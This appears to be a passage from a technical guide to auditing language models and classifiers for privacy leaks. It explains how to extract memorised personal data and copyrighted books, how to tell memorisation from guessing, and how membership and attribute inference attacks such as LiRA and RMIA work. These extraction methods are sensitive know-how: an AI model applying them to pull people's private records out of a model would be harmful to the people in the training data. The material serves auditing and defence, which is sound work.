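Exact matching can also miss real leaks. A model may write "1/1/1970" where the letter has "January 1, 1970", or drop the dashes from a phone number. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) warns that counting only perfect copies can falsely suggest that a model has memorised nothing. A script should therefore convert dates to one format and remove spaces and punctuation from numbers before comparing them.

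Approximate matching accepts small errors. It usually relies on edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. Subramani and colleagues divided this distance by the length of the true detail and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect copy scored 1. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, instead counted an email or home address as leaked if its total edit distance from the true one was 4 or less, and a date if it matched in any format.

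A limit of 4 is generous for short strings. The addresses jkim@firm.example and slee@firm.example differ by only four characters, so one would count as a leak of the other. "12 Mill Lane" and "87 Mill Lane" differ by two characters and are different homes. But an attacker who gets an account number with one unreadable digit has only ten possibilities to try. Reporting exact and approximate matches separately lets readers judge how much the approximate ones matter. It also helps to report matches on parts of a detail. Subramani and colleagues found that the models gave the correct area code about five times as often as the full phone number, although an area code is easy to guess if the text mentions a city.

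For image generators, the matching has to be approximate, because even a near-perfect copy will differ from the original in some pixels. The auditor prompts the model with the caption of a training image, generates many pictures and looks for any that are almost identical to the original. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) recovered photographs of individual people this way.

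### Separating memory from guessing

Many companies build email addresses from employees' names. If a prompt mentions Anna Berg and the company she works for, a model can guess "anna.berg@" followed by the company's domain without having seen her address. A correct guess of this kind is a typical false positive in extraction tests. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that in two of its prompt settings, most of the correct email addresses did not come from verbatim memorization.

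Personal details vary in how easy they are to guess. If the last seven digits of a phone number were random, 1,000 guesses would find the right number for about one person in 10,000. A date of birth within a 60-year range has only about 22,000 possible values, so 1,000 random guesses would find it for about one person in 22. A test that draws 1,000 outputs per person and counts every correct date of birth as a leak would therefore report leaks even from a model that was not trained on any of these people's data.

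The best way to tell memorization from prediction is to include a control group of people who aren't in the training data. Cooper and colleagues demonstrated this approach with Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries that appeared after the training data's cutoff. Given the preceding 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate they calculated from the newer passages was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was prediction. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so there were fewer matches but nearly all of them were evidence of memorization.

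The comparison also identifies prompts that give no evidence of extractable training data. When the researchers supplied a text and told a model to repeat it, the model did so equally often for training passages and new ones.

The insurer can apply the same method to individual letters. Suppose a claimant's account number appears in 12 of 1,000 outputs. The auditor counts how many control letters had their own account number appear at least 12 times, and calculates

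$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of controls. With one letter from each of the 2,000 held-out claimants and no control reaching 12, the result is 1/2,001, or 0.05%. If three controls reach 12, it is 0.2%. Cooper and colleagues show that an auditor who flags only letters with a value of, say, 0.1% or less will wrongly flag a letter from outside the training data at most 0.1% of the time. This limit applies to each letter separately, so a test of 10,000 such letters could still produce about ten false alarms.

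The guarantee holds only if the controls resemble the tested letters in everything except their use in training. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with unseen messages from a 2007 collection built for spam research. At the most permissive setting, the model reproduced under 1% of the unseen messages and over 5% of the Enron ones. The gap is reassuring, but part of it may come from the difference in style between office emails and spam. Some controls may also turn out to be in the training data. For example, one of the insurer's held-out claimants may appear as the other driver in someone else's letter. Cooper and colleagues had the same problem with a new novel that repeatedly quotes a poem by Edgar Allan Poe, so they removed such quotations from their control text. Leaving them in would make the test too cautious, because memorised controls raise the threshold that other text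 must pass to count as memorised.

A second control is a model that never saw the records. Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on private data and discarded every identifier that the original GPT-2 could already produce. This control matters more for larger models, because *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that they reveal more personal data even before fine-tuning. But it can exclude real leaks. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a famous person's illness. The original model can produce the name, so the method doesn't count it, although the diagnosis may come from the private data.

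The auditor can also check how much of the answer was already in the prompt. Luo and colleagues measured this overlap as the length of the longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the true detail, divided by the length of the detail. They tested three multilingual models on records in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers when given the 100 tokens before them. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. Among addresses with an overlap below 0.5, its success rate was almost zero. It often got phone numbers right because the prompt already contained a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

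Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated leaks of personal data. Their results cast doubt on the 19.6% that Subramani and colleagues reported for email addresses, because that figure is not controlled for overlap with the prompt or for guessing. But the two studies used different models and training data, and a strict overlap rule also discards some data that the model did memorise. For example, part of an address may match the prompt while the rest is an unusual domain that the model could only have memorised. An auditor can report hit rates separately for high-overlap and low-overlap records, and compare each with the held-out group.

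### Rates found in practice

Carlini and colleagues ran the first large extraction test without starting from any training data. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as GPT-2 giving a text a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They checked 1,800 of the samples by searching the web, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. Of these, 604 contained memorised text, including 46 with the names of people outside the news and 32 with contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals. Because the researchers had picked the most suspicious samples, the results don't show how often GPT-2 leaks in ordinary use.

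The ChatGPT study was larger, extracting more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200 in fees. Its researchers labelled 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal data in 16.9%. OpenAI's training data is secret, so they compared the outputs with nine terabytes of web text. This method missed many matches, finding copied text in 70 of 494 outputs, while searching the web by hand found it in 150. The 16.9% applies to outputs from an attack, which the team reported to OpenAI before publication. Ordinary conversations would have produced far less personal data.

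Lukas and colleagues studied a case closer to the insurer's. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, had each generate about four million tokens, and compared the personal identifiers in the output with those in the cases. The largest model in this comparison produced 23% of the identifiers in its training data. About 30% of the identifiers it produced appeared in that data, down from 50% after the first 500,000 tokens. An attacker who generates more text therefore finds more real identifiers, but any given identifier is less likely to be real.

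Recent models still give out personal details, but the rates depend heavily on the people tested. Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures. It gave a precise birthday in 100% of cases, a "consistent" email address in 58% and a "consistent" home address in 54%. Famous people's birthdays appear on many web pages, so the birthday figure shows little about private individuals. The email and home address figures are hard to interpret because an address that a model repeats consistently may still be wrong. In later experiments, the researchers trained artificial email and home addresses into the models wherever the original models gave several variants or nonsense.

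Those experiments tested Whiteout, a tool that fine-tunes a model to replace a person's real detail with an invented one. For each person and detail, Ha and colleagues drew 100 outputs, using ten prompts with ten random seeds each, and found no leaks after the fine-tuning. If a detail still appeared in 1% of a model's outputs, a sample of 100 would miss it about 37% of the time. The pooled result over many people is much stronger evidence, but 100 outputs would not be enough for a single claimant who has asked the insurer to remove an address.

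## Testing whether a record was in the training data

An extraction test finds only data that an attacker can make the model output. A membership test can detect weaker traces, because the auditor already has the record and only needs to find out whether the model was trained on it.

The fact that a person's record was in the training data can itself be sensitive. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model trained on patients with one disease. Similarly, suppose an addiction clinic trains a model to predict relapses from age, blood values and prescriptions. A life insurer that has the same measurements for its applicants could run each applicant's data through the model. If the insurer can tell that an applicant's record was in the training data, it knows that the applicant has been a patient at the clinic.

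Auditors also use membership tests as a general measure of leakage. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage. Every other attack on a training record needs the model to behave differently because of that record, and a membership test looks for any such difference. If the clinic's model would give the same outputs with or without one patient's file, nobody can use it to learn anything that only that file contained. According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), developers can run these tests on their own models before release as part of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

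### Comparing the loss with a threshold

The simplest test flags a record $x$ if the model's loss on it is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \mathcal{L}(x) < \tau$$

The auditor can set the threshold with records from outside the training data. If the insurer from the earlier example accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, it sorts the losses of its held-out letters and picks the value that only 1% of them fall below. The test takes one query per record and requires no further training.

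The loss threshold's weakness is that easy records have a low loss whether or not the developer trained on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained a classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs, and kept another 25,000 out. The loss threshold correctly classified about 60% of the pictures as members or non-members of the training data. But of the 1% with the lowest losses, which the test flags most confidently as members, only 48% were members, no better than chance. Of the 1% with the highest losses, all were non-members. The loss threshold is therefore better at showing that a record was not in the training data than that it was.

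### Reference models and the likelihood ratio

Carlini and colleagues solved this by working out which confidence is normal for each record. Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, has five steps:

1. Train a number of reference models, say 256, on random halves of a large pool of records, so that each record is in the training data of about 128 of them.
2. For each record, take the confidence $p$ that each reference model gives to the correct answer and convert it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This spreads out the values near 0 and 1, so that they roughly follow a bell curve.
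3. Calculate the mean and variance of $\phi$ for the models trained with the record ($\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}}$), and again for the models trained without it ($\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}}$).
4. Query the audited model and convert its confidence in the same way to get $\phi_{\text{obs}}$.
5. Compare how likely that value is under each of the two bell curves:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

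Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at the observed value. The auditor flags the record if $\Lambda$ is above a threshold.

A loss threshold and a likelihood ratio can rank two hypothetical patients in the clinic's data differently. The first patient is unusual. Reference models typically give the right answer with 73% confidence when trained without her record and 98% when trained with it. On the converted scale, these are means of 1 and 4. The second patient is an easy case, and the corresponding confidences are 99.75% and 99.82%, or means of 6 and 6.3. The audited model is 97% confident about the first patient and 99.9% confident about the second, which converts to 3.5 and 7. A loss threshold would flag the second patient before the first. But if all the standard deviations are 1, the likelihood ratio is about 20 for the first patient and only 1.3 for the second, so the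 evidence that the record was in the training data is stronger for the first.

This version requires training models on the records being tested. Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version that uses only models trained without the record, and calculates the chance that such a model would be at least as confident as the audited one. In the example, that chance is 0.6% for the first patient and 16% for the second. An attacker can train these models once and reuse them for any number of people. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version.

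On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the full attack flagged 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss threshold flagged none at that rate. Each CIFAR-10 model took the researchers six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another would take about a day. Using more than 64 models brought little extra benefit. With fewer than 64, the researchers recommend estimating a single variance for all records, because a handful of values can't give a reliable variance for each one.

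An outsider could run this attack too. It worked equally well when the reference models shared no training data with the audited model, and guessing the wrong model design had only a small effect. The attack was weaker when the reference data came from a different source.

The attack is strongest on unusual records. When the researchers added 1,000 pictures with random labels to the training data, they were much easier to detect than ordinary pictures. This is another reason to put rare records in the test sample.

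Overfitting is only a rough guide to which models need this test. Carlini and colleagues found two models with the same gap between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times more vulnerable than the other. Loss may be a better guide than accuracy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. A developer could track this ratio during training with almost no extra computation and run the attack on the versions where the ratio is high. Because the ratio is an average, it can't identify the patients at risk.

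### A cheaper attack

Training dozens of reference models takes a lot of compute for anything larger than a small classifier. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) reduced the number to one or two with a method called RMIA, which also compares the record with other records from the same population.

The auditor first divides the probability that the audited model gives to the record by the average probability that the reference models give it. For the unusual patient above, this would be 0.97 / 0.73, or about 1.33. The auditor then does the same for many comparison records $z$ from outside the training data. The score is the share of comparison records that the tested record beats by at least a factor $\gamma$:

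$$\text{score}(x) = \Pr_{z}\left(\frac{\Pr(x \mid \theta)\,/\,\Pr(x)}{\Pr(z \mid \theta)\,/\,\Pr(z)} \geq \gamma\right)$$

Here $\Pr(x \mid \theta)$ is the audited model's probability for the record and $\Pr(x)$ is the reference models' average. If the patient's 1.33 is higher than the values for 995 of 1,000 comparison records, her score is 0.995. With $\gamma = 1$, flagging every record that scores at least 0.99 should produce a false-positive rate of about 1%, so the auditor can choose that rate in advance.

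With one reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA flagged 1.19% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, against 0.48% for offline LiRA. In a test on 25,000 members and as many non-members, RMIA would correctly flag about 300 members and offline LiRA about 120, each with two or three false alarms. With 254 reference models, the relative gap was narrower, at 4.3% for RMIA against 3.4% for the full version of LiRA. RMIA's advantage therefore matters most to auditors who can train only a few reference models. The insurer, for instance, could make one or two by fine-tuning copies of its base model on letters it did not use for the assistant.

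### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

Suppose a test flags 60 of 1,000 records that were in the training data (members) and 10 of 1,000 that were not. It classifies 60 members and 990 non-members correctly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each group, is therefore 52.5%, barely better than guessing. But if half of the candidates are members, 86% of the records it flags (60 of 70) are members.

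As the comparison of tests A and B showed, a flag means less if members are rare. Suppose the life insurer tests 5,000 applicants, of whom 50 have been patients at the clinic. The test flags 3 of the 50 patients and about 50 of the other 4,950 applicants, so a flag is right only 6% of the time. In general, a flag multiplies the odds that a record is a member by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate:

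$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

In this example the factor is 6. If the test made a tenth as many false alarms, the factor would be 60:

| Share of candidates who are members | Flag is right, at 1% false positives | Flag is right, at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 98% |
| 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 1% | 6% | 38% |

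Balanced accuracy hides this because it gives a missed member and a false alarm the same weight. Many studies instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Carlini and colleagues object that more than half of this area comes from false-positive rates above 50%, where no attacker would operate. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower, and the full curve on a logarithmic scale.

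Measuring such a low false-positive rate requires a large control group. With one letter from each of the insurer's 2,000 held-out claimants, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to two letters, so a single odd letter would change the result by half. The insurer could also report the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is based on 20 letters.

### The dispute over large language models

The classifiers in these experiments saw each picture many times during training, whereas large language models usually go through their main training text, which is far larger, about once. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on the Pythia models, using the random split between training and test text in the Pile. One attack compared the model's loss with another language model's. Another, called zlib after a compression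 program, divided the loss by the compressed size of the text, so that repetitive text wouldn't look memorised. Across the whole Pile, the best attack on the largest, 12-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.56. Only GitHub code gave values above 0.6.

The researchers offered two explanations. One is that training made only one pass over the data, and attacks on other models did improve steadily as the number of passes rose. The other is that members and non-members share text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia passages from the test set also appeared somewhere in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in GitHub code. A passage can therefore count as a non-member even though the model trained on much of its wording.

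Earlier studies had reported much better results, with an AUC as high as 0.88 for GPT-3. Many of them took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so an attack could succeed by detecting a text's age. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *SoK*, a review of the field, using a classifier based on word counts, without a language model. On WikiMIA, a popular test set of Wikipedia passages, it reached an AUC of 0.99, mostly from the years mentioned. On a set of books, it detected whether the text used "didn't" or "did not".

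Meeus had found the same problem in an earlier study of books from the online library Project Gutenberg, despite matching members and non-members by year of first publication. The library's standard text at the start and end of each file had changed over time, so it could be used to identify members. Even without the first and last 10% of each book, the word counter's AUC was 0.89.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found the same fault in eight test sets. For each one they built a "blind" attack, which has no access to the model, and it did better than the best published attack:

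| Test set | Difference between members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Before 2017, after 2023 | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | Added to the library earlier or later | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (picture captions) | Originally English, or machine-translated | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
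| Scientific papers | February or March 2023 | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain certain terms, such as "GPT-4", the model OpenAI released that March.

An auditor can run the same check in an afternoon by training a word-count classifier on part of the member and non-member sets and testing it on the rest. If the classifier beats guessing, some of the attack's apparent success may come from how the records were chosen. Meeus and colleagues found an AUC close to 0.5 on the Pile's random split, as expected. But they found AUCs of 0.73 to 0.86 on several sources in a version that Duan's team had strictly filtered to remove non-members that overlapped with the training data. That filter had left mainly unusual texts among the non-members.

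Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a more careful test around OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible, after which the word-count classifier did no better than chance. Two of the 18 attacks tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68, and one of them, zlib, was among the simplest in the study. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than web pages. When they deliberately mismatched members and non-members, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, more than the 0.18 by which the best attacks beat chance on average.

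Most of these attacks didn't use reference models trained for the purpose, so they may have failed because they were weak. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack, having found it more effective than RMIA in this setting. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way and was only 0.55 for the largest. LiRA did much better when models went through the data more than once. For one small model, two passes through half of the data instead of one pass through all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

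Verdicts on single records were also unstable. For many training texts, LiRA had close to a 50% chance of identifying them as members, and just shuffling the training data differently could change the verdict. Longer texts and those that came late in training tended to be easier to detect.

The attacks in the study were far too expensive for a normal audit, and cheaper attacks are unlikely to do better on text that a model has seen only once. The insurer's claim letters are likely to be much easier to detect than the public text its base model learned from, because developers often go through a small fine-tuning dataset several times, and the auditor may be able to compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, as Ilić and colleagues did.

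A record can be flagged as a member even when it would be very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA had flagged most confidently, of which 713 were members, and calculated how easily the model would reproduce them. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one. The insurer should count membership and extraction results separately, because the letters with the highest membership scores are not necessarily the ones most likely to appear in a chat.

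Testing many texts together can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only with multiple documents. If a claimant's letters score half a standard deviation higher on average when they were in the training data, a test of one letter has an AUC of about 0.64. The average score of 16 letters varies only a quarter as much, so its AUC would be about 0.92 if the scores were independent. Letters from the same person resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller. An auditor who tests only single letters may still underestimate what an attacker could learn about a claimant with many letters on file.

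### Proving that a developer used a record

People increasingly want to use membership tests as evidence against a developer, for example in a copyright case. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is unsound for large commercial models. A fair accusation requires knowing how often the test would flag the record if the developer had not used it. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model many times without the record, but outsiders don't know the training data or the exact procedure, and retraining would cost too much anyway.

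Measuring false positives on other records doesn't establish the false-positive rate for the record being tested. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain letter would still give it a low loss, while other unused letters never get one. A check on the other letters would put the false-positive rate at 0%, but there would be a 50% chance of wrongly concluding that a model trained without this letter had used it. Comparing a published article with an unpublished draft can also mislead, because other websites may quote or discuss the article once it is public, and a model can learn its content from them even if its developer left out the article itself.

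Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: long passages extracted from the model, watermarks that the owner hid in the data before publication, and randomly generated records planted in the data.

This objection is much less serious for a company that audits its own model. The insurer knows which letters it used and can hold out claimants at random, so it can measure how often the test wrongly flags held-out letters. It still can't be certain from the test about one particular letter without retraining, but it can check its own files to see whether that letter was in the data.

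An outside auditor also has to check how a test handles records that closely resemble training records. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. A developer accused of using one patient's scan could show that the test also flags similar scans the developer never used. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error in language models. When they changed a tiny fraction of the words in a training text, the attacks confidently classified it as a non-member, although a version with one word changed would reveal nearly as much about the person in it. The auditor can measure both errors by adding slightly altered copies of some records to the test.

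When no records were held out at random, the auditor has to compare members and non-members that also differ in other ways. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) proposes a correction borrowed from medical research without randomised trials. The paper illustrates the problem with an algorithm that always returns the same output and so leaks nothing. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, a classifier can tell them apart by their vocabulary, and an audit that ignored this difference would report a leak.

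The auditor first estimates each record's propensity score, the probability that it was in the training data judging only by its content. A membership guess then counts as evidence of leakage only to the extent that it exceeds that score. As a simplified example, suppose the content of a letter suggests a 90% chance of membership, and the attack on the model raises this to 92%. The odds rise from 9:1 to 11.5:1, so the model has added very little evidence. If the content suggests 50% and the attack raises this to 92%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 11.5:1, and nearly all of the evidence comes from the model.

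The method needs no retraining and gave useful results on an image classifier and the small version of GPT-2. It works only if members and non-members overlap in characteristics such as date. If every non-member is newer than every member, the auditor can separate them by date alone and can't show that the model leaked anything. The auditor also needs some records whose status is already known, so the method measures how much a model leaks overall but doesn't settle whether a developer used one disputed record. It therefore addresses the problem of mismatched test sets but only partly answers Zhang and colleagues.

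### Attribute inference and ordinary guessing

The main objection to studies of attribute inference is that the attack may be ordinary imputation, which means predicting a missing value in a dataset from the other fields. Imputation requires some data about the population but no access to the audited model.

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), Jayaraman and Evans compared published attacks with imputation on census and hospital data. Imputation was more accurate than three of the attacks and about as accurate as a fourth. They concluded that, by the usual measures, attacks through the model's interface did not appear to pose a significant privacy risk beyond imputation. They then developed better measures and attacks that use the model's internal values.

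An auditor therefore needs imputation as a baseline, as well as the comparison with people outside the training data. Suppose the insurer has a model that predicts fraud, and an attacker wants to know which claimants have diabetes. The auditor hides that field for 1,000 claimants from the training data and 1,000 held-out ones. In each group, 10% have diabetes. The attack then names the 100 people in each group who seem most likely to have it:

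| Method | Correct out of 100, training group | Correct out of 100, held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10 | 10 |
| Imputation without the model | 40 | 40 |
| Attack, if the model leaks records | 62 | 41 |
| Attack, if the model only reflects a pattern | 60 | 60 |

The 21 extra correct answers in the training group are the evidence that the model retained those people's records. An auditor who reported only that the attack was right 62 times, against 10 for random choice, would greatly overstate the leak. In the last row, an attacker using the model guesses better than imputation does, but equally well for people whose data the insurer never used.

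Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since answering "no diabetes" for everyone would be right 90% of the time. The imputation also needs the same known facts as the attack and enough records to learn from. If the auditor trains it on a few dozen people, its predictions will be poor, and an attack that has learned only a general pattern will look like evidence of a leak.

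## Testing with access to the model's parameters

The insurer holds its own fine-tuned weights, so its auditor can run the model on the insurer's computers, without the chat window's filters or daily limit on questions. At a thousand questions per second, the auditor could ask 18,000 questions in 18 seconds, a number that would take an outsider with one account three months. The auditor can also compute the model's loss on any letter, along with its gradients and activations.

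### Scanning the fine-tuning set

With the weights, the auditor can calculate how often an account number would appear, instead of estimating it from many outputs. The auditor feeds the real letter into the model and reads, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the model will produce a passage word for word after a given opening:

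$$p = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} f_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here the first $a$ tokens are the opening and the next $j$ tokens are the passage. Hayes and colleagues, who proposed this measure, note that it takes no more computation than the usual test with a single output.

If the auditor supplies no opening, the formula gives the probability of the whole letter, which is tiny even when the model has memorised it well. For example, if the model gives each of a letter's 400 tokens a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole letter is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The auditor therefore uses the loss on the whole letter for membership tests and calculates extraction probabilities only for short passages.

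A scan of the insurer's letters has six steps:

1. Load the fine-tuned model and the exact base version it came from. Format each letter as the developers formatted it for fine-tuning.
2. Fix the temperature and any limit on the choice of tokens, because both change the probabilities. If the model may choose only among its 40 most probable tokens, for example, every other token has a probability of zero.
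3. Mark the details to test in each letter, such as policy numbers and diagnoses.
4. Run each letter through the model once and save the logarithm of every token's probability. Add up the logarithms over each marked detail and convert the sum back into a probability.
5. Do the same with the base model, and with the letters of the 2,000 held-out claimants.
6. Sort the details by probability and check a few of the highest by sampling. If the scan gives 12%, then 1,000 outputs should contain the detail about 120 times. A large difference suggests an error in the formatting or settings.

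Suppose a ten-digit account number splits into five tokens of two digits each. After the true opening of the letter, the fine-tuned model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 20%, 70%, 90%, 95% and 99%. The product is 11.9%, so someone who types that opening will get the full number about once in eight attempts. The base model gives each token about 1%, no better than guessing, so the product is about one in ten billion. Greedy decoding could have missed this leak because another token may have been more likely than the correct first token.

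The scan saves the most work on rare leaks. If a number appears in one output out of 100,000, the auditor must draw about 300,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it, while the scan needs one pass through the letter. Scanning the whole fine-tuning set means processing 80 million tokens per model, while drawing 1,000 ten-token outputs for every letter would mean generating two billion.

The result is exact, but only for one opening and one spelling. The auditor has to run the scan again for each prompt an attacker might use, such as a question that names the claimant. If a date can appear in several formats, the auditor can calculate the probability of each and add them up. A long passage has too many near-copies to list, so *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) searches for the most probable ones in OLMo 2 models. The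 models were often much more likely to produce a passage with a few deviations than an exact copy, while extraction rates for held-out passages stayed near zero. A low result from an exact scan may therefore understate the risk.

### What the method found in books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied this calculation to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The researchers split each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new one every 10 characters, because outsiders don't know how a developer divided the text. The first 50 tokens of each window served as the opening and the other 50 as the passage. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in 1,000. To reach that over 50 tokens, a model must give the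 correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B reached this threshold for only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages that the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the model reproduced nearly all of it when generating text without randomness.

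To test cases where memorisation was impossible or unlikely, the researchers also ran the scan on books published after the Llama models' training data ended, and on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only extractable passages were famous quotations and standard text such as copyright notices, which appear in many other places. In one novel from 2025, no other passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion. The gap between that probability and the threshold of one in 1,000 is strong evidence that the long passages they did extract were memorised.

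### Applying the method to personal data

The calculation works the same way for a claim letter, but the 0.1% threshold is too low for short details. A five-token number reaches it with an average probability of only about 25% per token. Some details are also easy to guess. If a letter has already given the claimant's age, about 365 dates of birth remain, and a model that guessed evenly among them would give the right one a probability of 0.27%, which is above the threshold. The auditor should therefore compare a short detail's probability with those of the same kind of detail in held-out letters, rather than use a fixed threshold.

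A scan needs the same check for overlap with the prompt as a sampling test. When Luo and colleagues computed the logarithm of this product for the email addresses and phone numbers they tested, high values again came mostly from prompts that already contained much of the answer.

Popular novels are also copied and quoted all over the web, while a claim letter may exist only in the insurer's files. The low rates for *Sandman Slim* suggest that a text with few copies is much safer in a large model. But the insurer's developers may have trained on each letter several times. The gap between the 0.6% average and the rate for *1984* is a good reason for the insurer to report the highest probabilities for individual people as well as the average.

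### Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base

The scan gives the auditor two losses for every letter, one from each model. The standard score, described in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), is the difference between the audited model's loss and a reference model's. For a fine-tuned model, the base model is a ready-made reference.

Fine-tuning also lowers the loss on letters the model has not seen, because the model learns the insurer's phrasing. Suppose the loss falls by 300 on a typical held-out letter and by 380 on a certain training letter. Only the extra 80 is possible evidence of membership, and the auditor needs to know how much the fall varies among held-out letters to judge whether 80 is unusual. Token-level losses help locate the evidence. In the example above, the loss on the account number fell from 23.0 to 2.1. A fall of that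 size on ten unpredictable digits is much stronger evidence than the same fall on a polite closing formula.

The auditor can also train a copy of the model for one more step on a record and measure how much the loss on that record falls. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* calls this reduction the "Optimization Gap". The gap tends to be smaller for records that were in the fine-tuning data, because training has already removed most of the loss it can. The paper offers a way to approximate the gap through the interface, but an auditor with the weights can measure it directly.

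### Whether parameters strengthen membership tests

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker who already has the loss gains anything from the other internal values. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that the best possible membership test needs only the loss, under an assumption about training. Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to different parameters. They assumed that the probability of any particular set of parameters depends only on its total loss on the training data. With and without the tested record $z$, that total differs by a single term, the loss on $z$. Everything else cancels, and the evidence for membership is

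$$\log\frac{\Pr(\theta \mid z \text{ in the data})}{\Pr(\theta \mid z \text{ not in the data})} = \frac{\tau(z) - \mathcal{L}(z)}{T}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the model's loss on the record, $\tau(z)$ is roughly the loss that models trained without it would have on it, and $T$ describes how random the training is. Reference models estimate $\tau(z)$, so on this account an auditor with good reference models has nothing to gain from the weights. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still gives this as a reason to study only black-box attacks.

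The proof applies only to attackers who can get the model's loss. The weights would therefore give an advantage to attackers who see only text, such as the insurer's customers, even if the assumption held.

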